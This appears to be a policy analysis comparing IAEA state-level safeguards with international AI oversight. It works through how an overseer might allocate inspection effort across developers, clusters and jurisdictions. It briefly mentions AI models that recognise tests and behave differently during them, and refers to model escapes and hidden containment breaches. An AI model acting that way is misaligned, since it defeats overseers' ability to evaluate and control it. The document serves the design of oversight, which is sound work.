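Countries with the same facilities and material received similar inspections under the Safeguards Criteria, but their inspections can differ under the state-level concept. Some governments objected when the IAEA described the concept in detail in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who had worked on safeguards at the IAEA, called the response "decidedly vitriolic".

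Russia, a leading critic, argued that judgements about a whole country could be subjective, and that the Agency might rely on intelligence from governments with political aims. Others worried that officials would inspect some countries more because powerful members disliked them, and that the Agency was changing the system without its members' clear approval.

The concern about intelligence had some basis. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Agency received documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and it found that they were forged. This shows that governments can pass on false information, though the Agency can sometimes catch it.

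The Agency held six technical meetings with its members in 2014 and then published its long reply. It made several commitments:

- Analysts study what a country could technically do and make no judgement about what it intends to do.
- They may consider only six factors: the type of agreement and the latest conclusion, the country's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its own accounting system, which inspection methods will work there, its cooperation, and the Agency's experience in the country.
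- The Agency follows the same procedure for every country with the same type of agreement.
- It checks information from other governments and asks the country concerned about discrepancies.
- The concept gives the Agency no new legal powers.

In 2025 the Agency said the aim was to "differentiate between States without discrimination". It had also asked experts from 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, to help define how long a secret facility would take to process enough material for a weapon. A standard that critics helped write is harder to dismiss as a rival's invention, though Russia's involvement doesn't mean it dropped its objections. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) supports the state-level concept.

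The reply answers the charge of discrimination better than the charge of subjectivity. Deciding how much a late report should affect inspections takes judgement, even though the lateness itself is a fact. Countries also cannot fully compare their treatment with a neighbour's, because the plans for each country are internal documents and the Agency discusses the relevant parts with the country concerned.

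The old rule was also unfair, because honest countries with many reactors bore much of the burden while a country with secret plants could receive few inspections. The treaty itself distinguishes between countries more sharply than any inspection plan does. Its five nuclear-armed members choose which facilities to offer for safeguards, and the Agency selects from those. JAEA counts only ten selected facilities across all five countries in 2024.

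### Developers and governments can read the plan

If an overseer always tests the newest leading model, a developer in third place knows it is unlikely to face a test. A developer that knows the date of a monthly review can release a model the day after. Similarly, a developer can train a model just below a compute threshold.

An overseer could deter some of this by testing the most important developers regularly and choosing other tests by a weighted draw. Every developer would have some chance of a test at any time, even just after its last one. If a developer could gain 1% of its turnover by hiding a breach of containment, and would lose a net 3% if caught, it should face at least a 25% chance of detection. If an investigation finds only half of hidden breaches, the chance of being investigated has to be at least 50%.

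Random timing helps against people who tidy up before a visit, but not against a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. To guard against tidying up, an overseer could copy the Agency's mailbox. Developers would submit time-stamped records of their internal tests and safety incidents every week, and the overseer would check a random few against the original logs. Developers would have to decide what to report before they knew which weeks the overseer would check.

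Analysing routes could help an AI overseer divide inspections among jurisdictions. A government or company in a country with few chips might build its own cluster, rent computing abroad, modify a downloadable model or steal a more advanced one. Building a cluster could take more than a year, while modifying a downloaded model could take days. Nearly all these routes would be near term by the Agency's definitions, so an AI overseer would need much shorter categories, perhaps less than a month, one to six months, and more than six months. Tracking chips would cover the building of clusters well, but would hardly cover the modification or theft of models.

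An international overseer could be fairer if it assessed every jurisdiction on the same factors. These might include how much computing the country has, whether its law gives inspectors access, how competent its own testing institute is and how it has answered earlier requests. The overseer could reasonably leave out the country's identity and alliances. If a country's institute tests its developers well, the overseer can use those results and do less there, much as the Agency takes account of national accounting systems. A country without an institute would then receive more outside attention, even if it lacked one only because it was poor, so the overseer could reasonably offer to help set one up.

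American testers would struggle to meet this standard because their instructions single out Chinese models. There may be good security reasons for this, but China is unlikely to accept the tests as neutral. A shared system would need rules that also applied to American developers.

### What nuclear inspectors have that AI overseers lack

The Agency can demand access because countries have signed binding agreements. No comparable treaty covers AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on companies' goodwill. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, but only over models with some connection to the European market.

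Even binding agreements can fail. A country can weaken inspections without refusing them, as Iran did when it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify some of the country's highly enriched uranium. In January 2026 it warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. Because the agreement was binding, the IAEA could still state which duties Iran had not met. An AI overseer that relies on goodwill may have no such duties to cite when it is refused access.

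Nuclear inspectors can also weigh and sample the material they are looking for. They add new deliveries to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock to estimate how much is missing. If they know the size of the measurement errors, they can calculate how often this test will be wrong. Suppose those errors give a plant's balance a standard deviation of 5 kg of plutonium. If inspectors investigate whenever more than 8.2 kg seems to be missing, they will have a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is missing, and will detect a loss of 8 kg about 48% of the time.

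An AI overseer has no such balance for dangerous capabilities. A developer can copy a model and still have the original, and a weak test result may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because overseers can count them and a chip can't be in two places at once. But overseers can learn little from a chip count about what a developer has trained.

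Agreed definitions might be the easiest of the three advantages to copy. The Agency and its members know what a significant quantity is and how quickly inspectors should detect its loss. AI overseers could start by agreeing on what counts as a breach of containment, how soon a developer must report one and what evidence shows that it is over. Without such definitions, a developer and an overseer can read the same logs and disagree in good faith about whether there was anything to report.

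## A worked allocation across eight AI actors

Even with agreed definitions, an overseer has to decide how many people to assign to each actor. This section works through the calculation for a hypothetical overseer with eight actors to watch. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real company or country.

The overseer has 13 units of effort for the next three months. A unit might be two people working full time. Each actor has a value v, the expected loss the overseer would prevent if it were certain to find any problem there in time. This accounts for the chance that there is no problem, so a value of 40 could mean a 20% chance of a problem that would cause a preventable loss of 200. Each unit has a 50% chance of finding a problem that earlier units missed. The nth unit assigned to an actor therefore prevents an expected loss of v × 0.5^n.

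| Actor | Value | 1st unit adds | 2nd unit | 3rd unit | 4th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three leading developers | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Each of two followers | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of two compute clusters | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| One jurisdiction | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

The overseer assigns one unit at a time, always to the largest gain still available. The first six units go to the three leaders, with each leader's first unit adding 20 and its second adding 10. The next two go to the followers and add 8 each. The last five add 5 each, with one going to each leader and one to each cluster. Each leader ends up with three units, each follower and cluster with one, and the jurisdiction with none, for a total gain of 131.

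Spending all 13 units on the leaders would avert only 113.75, because a leader's fourth and fifth units add little. A nearly even spread, with two units for each developer and one for every other actor, would avert 127. In this example, spreading too evenly reduces the total averted by 3%, while concentrating too much reduces it by 13%.

### Equal marginal gains

Moving any single unit of oversight would not improve the plan, because the least useful units in it add 5 each and the best use outside it, a second unit on a follower, adds 4. The plan follows the rule that one more unit should do about as much good at every actor being watched, which Eisenbach and colleagues applied to bank supervisors' hours.

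The rule is also central to the theory of search. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces that theory to a US Navy group that looked for hostile submarines in the Second World War. The US Coast Guard still relies on the theory in its software for planning rescues. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes searchers who gradually lower the rate of return they will accept until they have used all their effort. In the example, that rate falls from 20 to 5.

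With 26 units it would fall to 1.25, and at least 8 of the 13 extra units would go to the five smaller actors, so a bigger budget mainly spreads oversight more widely.

The plan can do badly if the overseer's estimates are wrong. Hong gives examples in which the best plan by the searcher's own beliefs always has a lower true chance of success than some other plan. If next quarter's only serious problem is in the jurisdiction, the 131-point plan has no chance of finding it, while the nearly even spread has a 50% chance. Hong also proves that the best plan by the searcher's beliefs is almost certain to succeed if the search goes on long enough, but 13 units allow only a short search.

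### How much the strength of the tests matters

If each unit has a chance p of finding a problem not yet found, the nth unit adds v × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). When p is 20%, a leader's first five units add 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3, while a follower's first unit adds 3.2. All 13 units therefore go to the leaders, but the last would go to a follower if p were above about 20.5%. Weak tests similarly concentrated inspections in the citrus study by Mastin and colleagues.

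| Chance of detection per unit | Original plan | All on the leaders | Nearly even spread | Best possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.0 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 94.4 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 96.7 |
| 50% | 131 | 113.75 | 127 | 131 |
| 80% | 160.6 | 119.9 | 166.7 | 166.7 |

The original plan is best for any chance between 37.5% and 60%, and it never loses more than 7% in the table. An overseer unsure how good its tests are could reasonably start with it.

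These figures assume that each unit of oversight misses problems independently of the others. If a fifth of the problems at every actor were impossible for any test to find, every gain would shrink by a fifth and the plan would stay the same. But perhaps only the leaders' models are capable enough to hide problems that well. The leaders' effective value would then be 32, and a third unit on a leader would add no more than a second unit on a follower.

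### How wrong the values can be

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. The table shows one for each group of actors, at a 50% chance of detection.

| Group | Assumed value | The original plan stays best between |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 40 | 32 and 80 |
| Followers | 16 | 6 and 20 |
| Clusters | 10 | 8 and 20 |
| Jurisdiction | 6 | 0 and 10 |

The allocation would stay the same even if the leaders were twice as important as the overseer thinks. But the clusters would lose their units if their value were more than a fifth lower than assumed.

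Multiplying every value by the same number also leaves the plan unchanged. The overseer therefore needs only the actors' relative values to divide its staff, but it needs the absolute size of the harm when it asks for a bigger budget or decides whether to intervene.

Changing one value at a time can miss the effect of errors that occur together. If each leader is worth 35 and each follower 19, both values are still within their ranges. But a follower's second unit now adds 4.75 and a leader's third only 4.4, so two units should move from the leaders to the followers.

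### When extra effort costs more, or less

So far, a leader's third unit of oversight has cost the same as its first. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) instead assumes that doubling the review effort at one point costs four times as much. Its model divides oversight among tasks in a single AI workflow, such as one where a model writes code and other models check it, to meet a quality target at the lowest cost.

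The model gives the most supervised work to agents that succeed about 75% of the time. Reviewers rarely find errors in the work of very reliable agents, and the work of very unreliable ones needs too much redoing. This resembles the earlier finding that a test is worth most when the overseer is undecided about intervening.

Effort spreads across more actors when each extra unit on the same actor uses more of the budget than the last. Suppose n units of effort on one actor use n² units of the budget of 13. Even with a 20% chance of detection, the best plan now covers seven actors instead of three, with two units on each of two leaders and one on every other actor except the jurisdiction. The same plan is best at 50%, so the strength of the tests matters much less than before.

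Azevedo calls the rising cost a standard assumption and does not measure it. The model's tests are simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. Its agents do not adapt to being checked, though a developer might, and it has no equivalent of rival companies.

An additional unit of oversight at a developer could achieve less than the first, because the developer's engineers can answer only so many questions at once and extra testers may end up waiting for them. But it could also achieve more, because part of the first unit goes to negotiating access and learning the developer's systems. If starting work at any actor takes one additional unit, the best plan at 50% covers only the three leaders and one follower. An overseer could find out which effect is larger by recording how much its staff get done in each additional week at the same developer.

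### When a follower jumps

This example again assumes a 50% chance of detection and equal costs, but one follower's value jumps from 16 to 60. Meta made a similar jump in April 2026 with its first new model in a year. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported that Meta was still tied for third among American developers in August.

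The follower already has one unit. A second now adds 15, a third 7.5 and a fourth 3.75. The overseer should move two units to the follower from uses worth 5 each, for a net gain of 22.5 − 10 = 12.5. Moving one more would lose more than the 3.75 it adds.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the follower has jumped without the overseer noticing. A perfect scan would reveal whether it has. The scan is worth 0.20 × 12.5 = 2.5, half the value of the least useful unit in the plan, so it is worth running only if it uses less than half a unit.

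If both followers would jump together, perhaps because they build on the same base model, one scan reveals both jumps. The overseer would then move four units and gain 25, which makes the scan worth 5, or one unit. If the followers jump independently, the overseer needs two scans, each worth 2.5.

These figures compare the scan with leaving the plan unchanged. Strictly, the comparison should be with the best plan the overseer could make without a scan, as in the guide by Jackson and colleagues. A follower with a 20% chance of having jumped has an average value of 24.8, so a second unit there adds 6.2. Even without a scan, the overseer would gain 1.2 on average by moving one unit to that follower. Compared with that plan, the scan adds only 1.3, or 2.6 if the followers jump together.

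| Chance that one follower has jumped | Value of a perfect scan if the plan would otherwise stay the same | Value compared with the best plan made without a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.8 |

A scan of one follower is never worth more than about 1.8 to an overseer that plans ahead, however likely the jump. A realistic scan is worth less. One that detects 70% of jumps and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases is worth 1.4 to an overseer that would otherwise do nothing and 0.2 to one that would move a unit in advance. Scanning therefore makes sense mainly when it takes very little effort, as with checking published benchmarks, or when one scan covers many developers.

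### Moving staff and keeping some in reserve

The gain of 12.5 assumes that staff are useful as soon as they move. If they lose half the quarter to handovers and training, two moved units do the work of one, and the gain drops to 5. If they lose the whole quarter, the move is a net loss.

The work lost in moving a unit of oversight is a reason to ignore small changes. If moves lost no work, the overseer should move a unit once the follower's value passes 20. If each move loses work worth 3, the overseer should wait until the value passes 32, twice its starting value.

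An overseer could instead hold one unit in reserve until it knows whether the follower has jumped. That unit would add 15 if there is a jump and 5 if there isn't, or 7 on average if the chance of a jump is 20%. It would add 5 in the original plan, or 6.2 if the overseer sent it to the follower in advance. Because a reserved unit starts later, holding it back is better than sending it in advance only if the delay reduces its value by less than about 11%.

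The case for a reserve is stronger when more surprises are possible. If each of the two followers has an independent 20% chance of jumping, at least one will jump 36% of the time. The reserved unit can go to whichever one does, so it adds 8.6 on average and is worth holding back even if the delay reduces its value by up to 28%. It could also go to a developer that nobody had listed. Less value is lost to the delay if reserve staff do useful work that they can easily interrupt, such as maintaining tests.

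Finding a problem early can also free some effort. *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection* (Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy, 2014) models surveyors who stop as soon as they find the species at a site and spend the remaining time at other sites. In one of its scenarios, this cut total costs by more than half for some limited budgets.

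That scenario assumed the species was present at most sites. If each leader in the example has a 20% chance of a problem, stopping early frees only about three quarters of a unit across the three. Finding a problem at an AI developer is also likely to create more work, as the escapes of 2026 did for the EU's AI Office.

### Where the probabilities would come from

The chance of detection is probably the easiest input to measure. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, which concerns searches for invasive snakes, suggests placing stand-ins at known locations and counting how many the searchers find. An AI overseer could similarly plant flaws in models and count how many its testers find. If they found 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of detection would run from 27% to 73%. That is too wide to settle the exact plan, but it rules out 20%,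 the chance at which all the oversight goes to the leaders. This estimate might be too high, since people probably search less effectively when there is rarely anything to find.

The overseer would need expert judgement to estimate the values and the chance of a jump. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them privately before someone combines the results. For each quantity, they give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth is within the range. As a check, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the check involved only one person.

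*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. The escapes would have caused this problem for anyone who asked experts about the leading developers in autumn 2026. It may help to ask experts about each developer's precautions before asking how likely a failure is.

Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both AI and the specific danger, such as cyberattacks. Skilled general forecasters might partly replace them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as a cheaper substitute for an expert panel, though an overseer should hesitate to use a leading developer's model to estimate the danger from that developer.

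The workshop's participants also noted that two risk models can disagree about the amount of harm and still rank the possible responses in the same order. That helps an overseer decide whom to watch first, but not how many units to give each actor, since the actors rank in the same order at 20% and 50% detection but the best plans are very different.

Experts can disagree widely about jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance at 20%, while superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) put it at 8%. The same disagreement about the follower would affect whether to send a unit there in advance, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a jump is above about 9%. But a perfect scan is worth 1.0 at 8% and 1.3 at 20% to an overseer that plans well,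 so the disagreement would hardly affect how much to spend on scanning.

Hong shows that searchers who combine their beliefs before planning can have a lower true chance of success than searchers who plan separately and then combine their plans. Averaging the two estimates and planning for a 14% chance could therefore do worse than making a plan for each estimate and combining the plans. With two followers, combining the plans might mean sending an extra unit to only one of them.

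Past forecasts suggest the estimates may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months a panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

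The overseer should therefore repeat the exercise, probably every quarter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. A developer that close behind could match the leaders' current abilities in about a quarter.

Eight actors form 28 pairs, and asking how closely each pair's risks are linked would take a long time, so the overseer can skip questions that would not affect the plan. In the example, the two followers are the most useful pair to ask about, because the answer could double the value of a scan.

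### Rare, extreme losses

A single best guess can badly misrepresent an actor's value. Suppose a problem at one developer would cause a loss of 10 in 99% of cases and 5,000 in the other 1%. The typical loss is 10, but the average is about 60. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for a distribution of harm over five years, which captures such cases better.

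The average still depends mostly on the 1%, which nobody can check. If the true figure is 2%, the average loss is about 110. But if each unit has a 50% chance of detection, doubling an actor's value justifies only about one more unit, since each unit halves what remains to be found. If the chance is 20%, doubling the value justifies about three more. Disputes about the size of a catastrophe therefore affect the plan more when tests are weak.

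Some extreme losses will be missing from the estimates. Participants in the workshop pointed out that a risk model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its results may be closer to a minimum than an average. The overseer can partly allow for this by giving every actor at least one unit. In the example, this moves one unit from a use worth 5 to the jurisdiction, where it adds 3. The move lowers the total of 131 by 2 and raises the chance of finding a problem in the jurisdiction from zero to 50%. The unit also provides some recent results, as Greece's exploratory tests did, and means that nobody in the jurisdiction could be sure of going unwatched.
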